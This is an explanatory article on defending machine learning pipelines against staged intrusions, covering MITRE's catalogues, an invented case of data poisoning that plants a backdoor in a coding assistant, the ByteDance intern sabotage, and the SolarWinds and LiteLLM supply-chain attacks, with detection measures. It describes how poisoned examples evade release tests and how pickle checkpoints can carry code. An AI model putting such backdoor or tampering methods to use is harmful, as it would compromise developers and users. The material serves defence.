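# Defending machine learning pipelines against long, staged intrusions

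## What a staged intrusion is and how it differs from a single attack on a model

A machine learning pipeline is the process that turns collected data into a running model. People gather and clean the data, training code on large clusters of processors fits a model to it, and servers run the stored model for users. The model consists mostly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A staged intrusion is unauthorised activity inside a pipeline that proceeds in steps, each making the next possible. An intruder might begin with one employee's password and end, weeks later, with a copy of the weights or a model that misbehaves when triggered.

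*Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on pipelines, notes that researchers have usually studied one family of attacks at a time, in controlled settings, and have rarely considered that data, training and serving share the same infrastructure. A staged intruder depends on that shared infrastructure. Public records of attacks on AI systems are also limited. Of the 89 attack scenarios that Tidjon and Khomh (2022) assembled in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, only 15 came from the main catalogue of such attacks, and 60 came from a general database of AI incidents. Few long intrusions into AI developers are publicly documented even now, so much of what anyone can say about them rests on cases from ordinary software companies and on the conduct of insiders.

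### The pipeline and what an intruder could want from it

At the start of the pipeline, engineers collect data from web pages, programming interfaces, sensors and paid crowd workers, then clean it, remove duplicates and store it in numbered versions. An intruder who can write to that store can add examples that teach the model something its developers never intended, which is called data poisoning. If the planted examples make the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, they have created a backdoor. Tampering with the rules that filter the data is harder to notice than tampering with the data itself, because a one-line change to a filter can alter the make-up of the whole dataset without adding a file.

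The next part of the pipeline is the training code, the settings of each run and the cluster that executes it. Here an intruder could spoil a competitor's research, use the processors for their own work, or plant a change that affects every later model. During a run the cluster writes checkpoints (saved copies of the weights and training state from which training can resume). An intruder could steal a checkpoint to get an unfinished model, or alter it to affect the training that builds on it. Before release the developer tests the model and somebody approves it; an intruder who has read the tests knows which changes they will miss. The approved weights go to a model registry (a store of finished models) and from there to the servers that answer users, where an intruder could copy the weights, swap them for others, or read what users type.

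Passwords, keys and tokens matter at each of these points. Tidjon and Khomh list them among the assets of a machine learning system, in the same layer as datasets, models and source code, which seems right. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites work by IBM's X-Force security team showing that attackers with valid credentials for widely used platforms, including Azure Machine Learning and Google Cloud Vertex AI, could poison training data and steal both models and data, none of which requires expertise in neural networks.

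### The stages

Security professionals call an intruder patient enough for such work an "advanced persistent threat", meaning a skilled, well-resourced group that keeps hidden access to a chosen target. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) used the term for trained adversaries who run campaigns over several years to obtain economic, proprietary or national security information. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, still used the term this way in August 2025, when it accused Chinese state-sponsored groups of a sustained campaign for long-term access to critical infrastructure networks.

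Hutchins and his co-authors at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin argued that defenders started too late, usually responding only after a break-in and treating it as the result of one fixable flaw. They proposed describing an intrusion as a "kill chain" of seven phases. The intruder researches the target, builds a malicious file, delivers it, gets it to run, installs a means of return, opens a channel for remote control, and only then acts on the objective. In the cases the company saw between 2004 and 2010, the file most often arrived by email, website or USB stick.

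Because each phase depends on the one before, a defender who blocks any single phase stops that attempt. Hutchins and colleagues also concluded that intruders reuse tools and infrastructure to keep their costs down, so every attempt the defender analyses makes the next one easier to stop. Their worked example has three attempts within seven months. The defender blocks the December attempt at delivery and discovers a previously unknown exploit while doing so. The March attempt gets past the delivery defences by a new route but reuses the exploit, and a defence at a later phase stops it. By June the defender has protections at most phases. Hutchins and colleagues even claimed that such intruders have no inherent advantage over defenders.

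That claim applies better to attempts to get in than to a long stay. Six of the seven phases are over once the intruder has remote control, and the seventh covers nearly everything that matters in a pipeline, from moving between machines to taking or altering data. The paper also suggests fewer defences for this last phase. It lists audit logs, limits on network service and decoy systems, compared with five defences for the remote-control phase. An intruder who already has a valid password can skip much of the chain, because there is no malicious file to build or deliver.

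MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, covers the later part in far more detail in ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) describes as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques based on real-world observations. A tactic is the intruder's goal for a step, and a technique is one way to achieve it. The version described in MITRE's *Updates - October 2026* had 15 tactics and 227 techniques in its section on company networks. Intruders need not follow the tactics in a fixed order and may return to the same one many times, so ATT&CK is a looser description than the kill chain and probably a more accurate one for a long intrusion.

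A staged intrusion commonly begins with first access, followed by persistence, which is any way for access or influence to survive restarts, password changes or repairs. The intruder then seeks wider privileges (permission to do more than the first account allowed) and moves from one compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation, which is called lateral movement. Next, the intruder collects whatever is of interest. The intrusion ends in either exfiltration, which is moving stolen data out of the victim's systems, or sabotage.

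MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a companion catalogue for AI systems, has 16 tactics, and MITRE ties 14 of them to counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers any route to a model, from a public interface to full knowledge of its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on a model, for instance by training a stand-in for it or by poisoning the real one. Some of that preparation happens on the attacker's own machines, where the victim can do little about it.

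For staged intrusions, though, the additions to the familiar tactics are more useful. Under persistence, MITRE lists poisoned training data and manipulated models that an intruder leaves behind. This broadens the term, which in an ordinary network mostly means that the intruder can come back. A poisoned dataset doesn't let the intruder back in, but it preserves their influence after the defenders have closed every account. Under lateral movement, MITRE lists model registries, experiment trackers, notebooks and training pipelines as likely destinations, along with AI agents, because agents commonly hold more permissions than a standard user account.

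This view is recent. MITRE added the two model-specific tactics to the catalogue in May 2021 and lateral movement only in October 2025. ATLAS seems to have started closer to a list of attacks on models and moved towards describing intrusions, while ATT&CK started with intrusions and now has AI-focused techniques of its own. Their tactics do not fully match. According to MITRE's *Updates - April 2026*, ATT&CK's maintainers split defence evasion into stealth and impairing defences that month, but ATLAS still has the single older tactic. MITRE also labels ATLAS techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realised, and readers should check the label before assuming that intruders actually use a technique.

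### From a stolen password to a changed model

In an invented example, a laboratory trains a coding assistant and gives it further training on selected examples every quarter. On day 1 an intruder logs in with an engineer's password, bought from criminals. This step, called first access, raises no alarm because the login is valid. On day 3 the intruder establishes persistence by adding a second way to sign in to the same account, so that changing the password will not lock the intruder out.

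For three weeks the intruder mostly reads, which both MITRE catalogues class as discovery. The intruder learns from internal documents when the next training run will start. They also show that two people review every change to the training code, while an automated job adds new examples to the dataset without review. On day 26 the intruder finds that job's key in a shared notebook. The key gives write access to the dataset store, which the engineer's account lacked, so the intruder now has wider privileges. Using the key to enter the store is lateral movement. The intruder also uses the engineer's account to open the experiment tracker and collect the tests that the laboratory runs before each release.

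On day 40 the intruder makes harmless wording changes to a few examples to see whether anyone asks about them, and nobody does. On day 61 the intruder adds examples that pair a certain comment in a program with insecure code. The training run starts on day 70. The new model passes its tests, none of which contains the comment, and is deployed to the servers on day 84.

On day 101 an administrator notices that the engineer's account is active while the engineer is on holiday. The dwell time, the time between an intruder's first access and the discovery of the intrusion, is 100 days. The laboratory closes the account and replaces the key, which ends all of the intruder's access but leaves the backdoor in the model.

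Dwell time measures how late the intrusion was discovered. It is a poor guide to how long the intruder needed, since the intruder here had finished by day 61, and it doesn't show when the damage ends. If the laboratory checks only for accounts that are still open, it will close the incident while the altered model is still in use.

### What time buys and what it costs

The intruder did very little for most of those hundred days, and the idle stretches helped the intrusion. The intruder spent some of that time learning what normal activity looks like. MITRE notes that legitimate credentials make an intruder harder to detect and that intruders often make their control traffic resemble ordinary traffic, but both techniques require knowing the organization's routines. The harmless edit on day 40 tested whether the defenders would react, and the intruder needed a few weeks without a response to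 judge the result. The intruder then had to wait until day 70 because a change to a dataset has no effect until a training run uses it. An intruder who wants to alter a model therefore has to stay in the system, or leave something behind, until the developer's next training run.

Time also lets an intruder combine footholds. With only the dataset key, the intruder would have had to guess which changes the laboratory would catch, and the tests would have been useless without the key. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a more technical example. Poisoned training data can make a model memorise particular records more strongly, which lets a second attacker, who only queries the finished model, tell more reliably whether a given record was in the training data. The paper considers separate adversaries who cooperate, but a single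 intruder with enough weeks could presumably do both.

Each extra step in a staged intrusion, such as another account, test edit or copied file, gives defenders another chance to notice it. If they notice each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* steps all pass unnoticed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2%, an intruder gets through ten steps unnoticed 82% of the time and through forty steps 45% of the time.

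The independence assumption is doubtful, however, and probably overstates the defenders' chance of detecting the intrusion. Steps taken through the same account tend to escape notice together. If the laboratory keeps no log of writes to the dataset store, *p* is zero for everything the intruder does there, and further steps there do not raise the chance of detection. Hutchins and colleagues observe that an analyst who detects one phase can assume that the earlier phases succeeded and has to reconstruct them. A long stay makes this harder. If the laboratory deletes its logs after sixty days, then on day 101 it has no record of the first forty days, when the intruder first logged in, added a sign-in method, discovered the key and made the test edit.

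### Three attacks that need no way in

News reports and research papers often discuss staged intrusions together with attacks that never enter the developer's systems. One of these is the adversarial example, an input crafted to make a finished model err without changing the model itself. The attacker adds a change δ to an ordinary input *x*, choosing δ to make the model's error as large as possible. An attacker who has the weights can calculate δ, while one who doesn't sends queries and adjusts δ based on the answers.

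Poisoning from outside does change the model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, identified three shared resources that an attacker can taint without entering a developer's systems: public datasets, pretrained models and software tools. With web data, the attacker publishes material and hopes that the developer collects it. Unlike the intruder in the invented case, this attacker cannot see whether a filter removed the material or which run used it. Software tools are a borderline case, since CSET notes that flaws in them already let attackers into the computers that use them. When that happens, tampering from outside becomes the first step of a staged intrusion.

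The third is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which is a standard and legitimate technique unless it violates the provider's terms. In a September 2026 warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The requests went through developers' customer interfaces, cloud providers and resellers, with proxies to hide their origin.

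The agencies call this unauthorised access because it broke the terms of use. They also match the campaigns to ATLAS tactics, including privilege escalation, discovery and exfiltration, as Help Net Security reported in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A distiller with a customer's account gets answers but no weights, and ends up with an imitation of the model rather than the original that an intruder would have after copying the weights. The shared vocabulary obscures this difference by making distillation sound like a break-in.

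| | Access needed | Knowledge gained | Attempts | What remains afterwards | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Permission to submit inputs | How the model responds to chosen inputs | One, or many queries to a single model | An input that works until the developer changes the model | Training against such inputs; input checks |
| Poisoning from outside | A place to publish what the developer will collect | Almost none before release | One placement or several, without feedback | Altered behaviour in models trained on the data | Vetting of sources; filtering; records of where data came from |
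| Distillation | Customer accounts | The model's answers, in bulk | Millions of requests | An imitation in someone else's hands; the original unchanged | Identity checks; usage monitoring; altered responses |
| Staged intrusion | An account or machine inside the organisation | Schedules, code, tests, credentials | Many steps, each informed by the last | Stolen weights, changed data or models, ways back in | Narrow permissions; logs that link steps; isolated weights; clean copies to rebuild from |

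The defences barely overlap. The agencies advise developers to look for signs such as new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, and to share what they find with other providers and cloud platforms. Even if a laboratory did all of this well, the intruder with the dataset key would never encounter these measures. Likewise, securing the weights does not stop a customer from copying the model's abilities one answer at a time.

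The phrase "advanced persistent threat" groups duration, skill and number of stages, but these are separate properties and each needs its own evidence. According to the agencies, the distillation campaigns have lasted nearly two years, and the operators have some skill, since their systems switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one. Yet the operators do not work through a sequence of stages inside the victim's network. An employee with legitimate access to a training cluster could do damage for three months in a single stage and with modest skill, while an attacker with good automation might go through every stage in a weekend. A weekly log review would have a dozen chances to catch the employee but would probably come too late to stop the weekend attacker.

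## ByteDance, 2024: two months of sabotage inside a training cluster

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, had an employee much like this in 2024, an intern on a commercial technology team that was developing image and video models. He already had an account on the cluster where his colleagues trained their models. He now admits that he interfered with a colleague's work, but how he did it, how long it lasted and how much damage he did are still in dispute.

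### From the dismissal to the judgment

ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024 and publicly confirmed the dismissal on 19 October, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media. The company accused him of maliciously interfering with the training runs of one research project, but denied any effect on its commercial projects, online services or large models. According to the rumours, he had disrupted more than 8,000 processors and caused losses of about $10 million. Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* that ByteDance called those figures "seriously exaggerated". ByteDance did not publish its own figures.

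In an internal notice on 5 November, ByteDance dated the interference to June and July and blamed the intern's dissatisfaction with how his team allocated resources. According to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, the company had also reported the intern to two industry associations and his university. Later that month, a district court in Beijing accepted the company's claim for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

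The intern denied everything at this stage. Company insiders said ByteDance first left the matter to the university, then sued because he kept insisting that another intern was responsible, according to Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training*. He also complained to the police that people were spreading false rumours about him, according to UDN's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*.

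By October 2026 the court had found him in breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit all his wages, according to IThome's *挑战李飞飞*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. The award is a sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for. He had also changed his account. He told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free processors for other researchers, and that this was wrong. *双面田柯宇* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, reports that he said in a podcast that he had done this about five times over ten days, and that he denied tampering with any underlying system. It describes the appeal as undecided. Either his account or his accusers' could amount to a breach of contract, so the judgment does not establish what he did to the cluster.

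ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) doesn't establish how much it lost in total. Lawyers quoted by TechNode considered the amount in line with direct losses such as wasted computing, which seems plausible. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, $1.1 million buys about 550,000 hours, enough to keep 800 processors busy for 29 days. The amount leaves out salaries and delay, and it is about a ninth of the rumoured loss.

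### What former colleagues allege

The technical allegations come from people who say they worked with the intern, and ByteDance has confirmed only the general charge that he wrote and altered code. In October 2024 a group of them posted anonymous accusations, which ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* translated. They accused him of at least two months of attacks, which included altering PyTorch, the team's training software, along with its random seeds and optimisers, ending processes at random, changing colleagues' model weights and hiding a login backdoor in checkpoints. By their count he had harmed nearly 30 employees and wasted almost a quarter of a year's work. They wrote that he also attended the daily meetings held to find the fault and revised his code based on what he heard.

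Former teammates published a much longer report in October 2026, on the afternoon the podcast appeared. Huxiu, which summarised the report, warns that it gives only one side's account and that the intern had not publicly answered it. The teammates date the first interference to March 2024. A fellow intern was then training an image model on fewer than a hundred processors, and his model produced only noise. He spent weeks adjusting settings and checking the storage system. The trouble ended when he stopped using the team's shared copy of certain files, downloaded clean ones from the public source and locked them. Months later, the team found code in its own change history that corrupted the numerical representations of captions.

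According to the same report, a video project running on about a hundred machines began to fail in May. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock and met twice a day. Early on 30 July, one of them checked a suspect machine and found that someone had altered a PyTorch file that distributes training data among the processors. Apart from the people responsible for that machine, only the intern had logged in during the relevant period. He told his supervisor that he had logged in to study the code. The next day, the team found scripts in his storage that matched the failures of the past months.

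If the scripts and logs are genuine, they are hard to reconcile with five shutdowns in ten days. The different starting dates are less of a problem for the accusers, since the anonymous group wrote in 2024 that two months was only what they could trace so far. ByteDance called the video project research, while Huxiu describes it as a core product effort with dozens of researchers.

Huxiu also points out that the alleged methods conflict with the intern's stated motive, a protest over computing power. Shutting down a job frees its processors for somebody else, while a job that hangs or goes on training a ruined model keeps them occupied. This is a good argument against the stated motive, but only for a reader who already accepts that the intern used those methods.

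### Why sabotage can pass for bad luck

An insider who doesn't disguise the damage gets caught quickly. In September 2024 an engineer at another Beijing company used an old account to delete 89 terabytes of data, including training material and models. Maintenance staff noticed after 17 hours, and a court later sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, as Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reported. Sabotage that makes training runs fail is usually harder to notice than deleted files, because training runs fail all the time.

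*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a large language model on about 16,000 processors. In 54 days the run stopped 466 times, and 419 of the interruptions were unplanned. Meta attributed about 78% of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Six involved silent data corruption, in which a processor produces wrong numbers without reporting an error.

If failures rise in proportion to the number of processors, those figures imply that a cluster of 800 (a hundred machines with eight each) would suffer an unplanned interruption roughly every two and a half days. Huxiu reports that the video project at first broke down every two or three days, so that rate alone gave no reason to suspect a person. Later, runs failed only two or three hours after each restart, about 25 times the expected rate.

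Clusters differ widely in reliability, so the comparison is loose, but a team that knows its own normal failure rate can make a better one. At one failure every two and a half days, three or more in a single day should happen less than once in a hundred days if failures are independent. A jump like that shows that something has changed, though the cause could be a faulty software update. A corrupted file that never stops a run would not affect the failure count.

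Each change that the former colleagues allege has an innocent counterpart.

| Alleged change | What the team would see | Honest fault that looks the same | A check that could tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds or the order of data | Results that nobody can reproduce | A seed that someone forgot to set | Compare the examples used with the planned order |
| Optimiser | Error that climbs suddenly, or a model that slowly gets worse | Learning rate set too high; a bad batch of data | Repeat the same steps with a clean copy of the library |
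| Killed processes | Hundreds of processors waiting for one | A network or hardware fault | Record which account ended the process |
| Altered weights | A good model that performs badly when reloaded | The wrong version of a file; disk damage | Compare the file with a fingerprint taken when it was saved |
| Corrupted shared files | A model that never learns | A poor design or poor settings | Fetch the files again from their original source |
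| Code in a checkpoint | Failures that return after a machine is rebuilt | A faulty start-up script | Load the weights from a format that cannot hold code |

Random seeds are an example of why the confusion is so easy. A seed is the number from which a program generates its apparently random choices, such as the order of the training examples. If the seed is fixed, the program makes the same choices every time, so an engineer can rerun a failure to study it. Changing the seed doesn't necessarily make the model worse, but it prevents the engineer from repeating the failure, which makes other faults harder to find.

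The optimiser decides how far to move each weight after a batch of examples. If it moves them too far or in a poor direction, the error rises sharply. The same happens when an honest researcher chooses aggressive settings, so the natural response is to try gentler ones and wait a few days for the result. Large jobs can also be disrupted without any subtlety, because the machines pause regularly to combine their results and a single missing process can leave all the others waiting.

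### Checkpoints that can run code

The alleged use of checkpoints would have been the most persistent part of the sabotage. Early rumours, reported in am730's *TikTok母企字節跳動實習生向AI訓練模型「投毒」被炒 否認損失慘重*, held that the intern had planted harmful code in a model his team shared. A model is a collection of numbers, but some file formats allow a model file to contain a program as well.

PyTorch traditionally saved checkpoints with pickle, Python's general method for storing objects. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the objects, which can include function calls. This lets a researcher save a whole training session, including custom parts, and restore it in one step. But whoever writes the file can choose the functions, and the computer runs them with the permissions of whoever opens it.

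A team that suspects its machines will usually rebuild them and resume from the latest checkpoint. If the saboteur has planted code in that checkpoint, loading it compromises the rebuilt machines. The code also runs under the account of the colleague who loaded the file, so the logs will record that colleague's name instead of the saboteur's. am730 reported that in 2024 the intern claimed somebody else had exploited a flaw to change the model code and frame him. ByteDance's investigators rejected this, but on a cluster where opening a file can run another person's program, an account name in a log is weak evidence on its own.

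Attackers can't use this route with file formats that hold only numbers. A safetensors file contains blocks of numbers and a short description of each (its name, type and dimensions). The loader only copies the numbers into memory, because the file has no instructions to follow. PyTorch also now loads its older files by default in a restricted mode that refuses most functions.

Neither measure stops someone with write access to the checkpoint store from changing the weights, and a safe format will still load the changed weights. If a team converts only the weights and leaves the rest of the training state in pickle, loading that state can still run malicious code. Old checkpoints need converting too, on an isolated machine, because the conversion has to open the pickle files.

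### Checking the code and repeating the run

Code review would have helped with some of the alleged changes. The corrupting code from March was in the team's change history, where a second reader could have objected before it ran. But reviewers would never have seen the file that the engineer found on 30 July, because they read proposed changes to the team's own code and this file belonged to an installed library on one machine.

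Comparing hashes would have exposed that file. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. Before a job starts, a cluster can hash every library file and compare the results with a list taken from the official release. The former colleagues claim that the altered files kept their original dates, which would defeat a check of modification times but not a comparison of hashes. The list has to be stored where the cluster's users cannot change it, and signing it (attaching proof of who issued it) guards against someone replacing it.

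Researchers change their own training code many times a day, so a team can't require a fixed hash for everything. It can require fixed hashes for libraries, which change rarely, and record the exact version of the rest with each run. The hash check covers only the files it reads, so it misses a program already altered in memory, as well as corrupted data unless the team also hashes the data.

Repeating part of a training run tests the calculation itself. If θₜ is the weights at step *t*, *b*ₜ the batch of examples and *s* the random seed, the next weights are θₜ₊₁ = *F*(θₜ, *b*ₜ, *s*), where *F* is the training code. Someone with an earlier checkpoint and the same examples and seed should be able to recompute a later checkpoint. The second run has to use separate machines built from clean copies of the software, because a machine with the same altered library will reproduce the same wrong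 result.

Repeating the whole run would double the computing, but repeating a sample may be enough. Suppose a 60-day run saves a checkpoint every hour, which divides it into 1,440 stretches. If tampering affected 5% of them and the team repeats *k* stretches chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one affected stretch is about 1 − 0.95ᵏ. Repeating 45 gives a 90% chance for about 3% more computing. If the saboteur altered only one stretch, the same 45 repeats have a 3% chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore much better at catching repeated sabotage than a single change to a model.

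Exact agreement is also hard to get. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and thousands of processors working in parallel don't always finish in the same order. Teams can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, or accept small differences that a saboteur could use to hide changes. An accidental hardware fault can also produce a mismatch. The useful next step is to run the same job on other machines, because a mismatch caused by a defective processor should disappear unless the code or the checkpoint is also at fault.

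A repeat run on too few machines can miss the problem. In Huxiu's account, ninety-nine machines would run normally while one produced absurd values, but that machine passed when the engineers took it out and tested it alone. This could be explained by a defect that appears only under the full load of a large job, or by code written to act only in particular jobs. A repeat run therefore has to closely match the real one, with the same number of machines and the same settings, which makes each repeat expensive.

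Comparing intermediate checkpoints takes much less compute. In the simplest form of parallel training, every machine holds a full copy of the model, and the copies should be identical after each update. Hashing them every few minutes would reveal drift on one machine soon after it began, instead of weeks later when the model collapses. However, very large models are split across machines, which leaves fewer copies to compare, and the check would miss sabotage that changes every copy in the same way.

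None of these comparisons would have caught the corrupted captions from March. The files were already wrong when training read them, so a clean machine would have produced the same useless model from them. The fellow intern solved the problem by replacing the files, apparently without knowing that anyone had tampered with them.

### Logs, and who hears the diagnosis

According to the intern's former teammates, login records connected him to the altered machine. That evidence was available only because the records had survived. Anyone with administrator rights on a machine can usually edit the logs stored there, so each machine should immediately send its log entries to a separate server where entries can be added but not changed. A suspect can still stop a machine from sending entries, but the resulting gap is a reason to investigate.

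Even good logs would have had gaps here. The teammates allege that some commands passed between machines through files in shared storage, which requires no login on the receiving machine. A cluster needs records of who wrote each file in a shared folder and which process then read it. It also needs narrower permissions, since an intern on one project had no obvious need to change system files on another project's machine. The intern had been at ByteDance for three years, so vetting him again when he joined the team would probably have achieved little.

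His alleged presence at the meetings did the most to prolong the search. Engineers diagnose a fault by listing possible causes and running tests to rule them out. With 16 possible causes and tests that each rule out half of those remaining, four tests are enough. But an insider who knows which test is planned can suspend the interference while it runs. If the first test comes back falsely clean, the engineers rule out the eight causes that include the real one, and the other three tests cannot find it. They are then likely to conclude that the hardware is unreliable in some way they don't understand.

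The defence is to separate the people who investigate a fault from those who could have caused it. Once failures far exceed the normal rate, or keep disappearing under test, a small group with no accounts on the affected project can take over part of the search. It should choose its tests without announcing them and let the ordinary meetings continue, since cancelling them would warn the saboteur. The drawback is that the group excludes the people who understand the training code best, because they have access to it. In a cluster where nearly every failure is accidental, people will also soon stop reporting failures if a manager treats each one as a crime.

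In Huxiu's chronology, the supervisor questioned the intern on 30 July, but the team did not secure the scripts from the intern's storage until 31 July, so he could have deleted them overnight. Investigators can avoid this risk by copying a suspect's storage and suspending the account before asking any questions.

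## SolarWinds and LiteLLM: tampering with the software a pipeline trusts

Comparing hashes with the official release would have exposed the altered file that ByteDance's engineers reportedly found, but it cannot reveal tampering when the official release is itself malicious. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder tampers with software at its supplier, and the victims then install it as a routine update. Training clusters depend on much outside software, and most of it runs with the permissions of whoever installed it.

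The reference case is a Russian state operation against SolarWinds, a software company in Texas. The operation had nothing to do with AI, but the process the intruders attacked is much like training because it turns material that people can inspect into a product that they mostly can't.

### SolarWinds, 2019 to 2020

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their own networks. Orion needs wide access to those networks, which made it a good place for attackers to hide. In April 2021 the US government attributed the operation that exploited Orion to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

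SolarWinds never established how the intruders got in. In a May 2021 update, it said they had most likely exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software, guessed passwords or tricked an employee. It also reported that the intruders had been in its development systems and email for at least nine months before they tried to change anything, which puts first access around January 2019. The company believes they copied source code during this time.

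According to the timeline SolarWinds published in January 2021, the intruders carried out a trial run from 12 September to 4 November 2019. They inserted harmless code into Orion, customers received it in an October release, and nobody raised an alarm. The intruders now knew that they could alter the product and that the altered version would pass the company's tests. They waited three and a half months before using the real backdoor on 20 February 2020.

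A build turns the source code that people write into files that computers run. According to CrowdStrike, a security company that investigated for SolarWinds, the intruders left a program on the build machines that checked every second whether a build of Orion was under way. During a build, the program checked that one source file was the version the intruders expected, since a mismatch might have caused an error that somebody would investigate. It then swapped the file for a version containing the backdoor, let the build finish and put the original back. The backdoor was never in SolarWinds' code store, so no reviewer could have found it there.

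SolarWinds then signed the backdoored update with its own certificate, as it did every release, and customers could install it from 26 March. On 4 June the intruders removed their program from the build machines. An inspection that summer might have found those machines clean while customers were still running the backdoored software.

SolarWinds estimated in a December 2020 filing with the US securities regulator that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The backdoor stayed idle for up to two weeks on each network, then sent its operators enough information to identify the victim. The operators then chose which victims to pursue. SolarWinds later estimated that fewer than 100 customers were hacked this way. If both estimates are close to their limits, the operators pursued about one customer in 180. Each additional break-in would have given another security team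 a chance to notice, so attacking so few customers probably did as much to keep the operation secret as the technical disguise did.

One of the chosen customers was FireEye, a security company. Its staff investigated a sign-in involving a newly registered phone, discovered that someone had stolen the company's hacking tools, and traced the intrusion to Orion. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December 2020, 261 days after the first malicious release and about 23 months after the earliest known access.

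### The same steps in a training pipeline

Each step at SolarWinds has a fairly close counterpart in a training pipeline.

| At SolarWinds | In a training pipeline |
|---|---|
| Months of reading source code and email | Reading training code, data filters and the tests used before release |
| Harmless code in an October release | A trivial change to some examples or a setting, to see whether it reaches the finished model |
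| A source file swapped during the build | Data or calculations changed on the cluster during a run, with the stored originals left intact |
| SolarWinds signs the release | The developer signs the weights and adds them to the model registry |
| Operators choose among infected customers | A trigger that only the chosen victims' inputs contain, or that the attacker supplies |
| Removal from the build machines | A clean cluster after the run, and a backdoor that remains in the weights |

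The comparison with SolarWinds is weakest when investigators need to work out what an intruder affected. FireEye's analysts could take the malicious Orion file apart and read what it did. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights this way, so a laboratory that suspected an intrusion in its cluster would have much more trouble telling whether a given model was affected. Ordinary software builds also happen often and take only minutes or hours, which gave the SolarWinds intruders many chances to practise. Someone tampering with a large training run may get only one or two attempts a year, though each lasts for weeks.

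The Orion backdoor contacted its operators, who could then choose which victims to pursue. A file of weights can't contact anyone by itself, so an attacker would have to choose the victims in advance through the trigger, for instance a phrase found only in one company's code, and might never learn whether the attack had worked.

### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source library that programs use to send requests to models from many providers. Its compromise in March 2026 began with Trivy, an Aqua Security tool that searches software for known flaws. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's release automation in late February and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still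 worked. The replacement took a few days, during which the attackers could have used a valid token to steal the new credentials, according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026).

On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy inside automated builds. The owner of a version label can point it to different code, so a build set to use an old version now fetched the attackers' code. That code stole whatever passwords it could find and then ran the real scan, so users saw the output they expected. The malware contained a claim that it was the work of TeamPCP, a known criminal group. Aqua Security considers this plausible because the methods match, but warns that the claim could be deliberately misleading.

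LiteLLM's build process ran the scanner Trivy without fixing its version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and technology chief, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that every step of the build also shared one environment, which held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. Trivy could therefore read those passwords, although it had no need to publish anything. Dholakia and Jaff believe the attackers got the passwords this way, and the operators of PyPI, the public store from which most Python users install packages, give the same explanation.

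On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process, and soon followed it with 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched for passwords stored in program settings, keys for logging in to other machines, cloud and database credentials, and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address resembling LiteLLM's own. In an AI company, such credentials can give access to dataset stores, checkpoints and training clusters.

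The sources disagree about how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. NHS Digital's alert, *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, puts the upload at 10:39 UTC and the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours later. PyPI hosted the package and quarantined it, so its figure deserves more weight than LiteLLM's, but the 27-minute difference between the two longer figures remains unexplained. LiteLLM says anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 that day may be affected.

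During those hours, users downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, there would have been about 258,000 downloads of all versions in that time, so a little under half fetched whatever version was newest. The number of victims is harder to estimate. Automated builds download the same package repeatedly, which inflates the count, but a single download can become part of a software image that runs on hundreds of machines.

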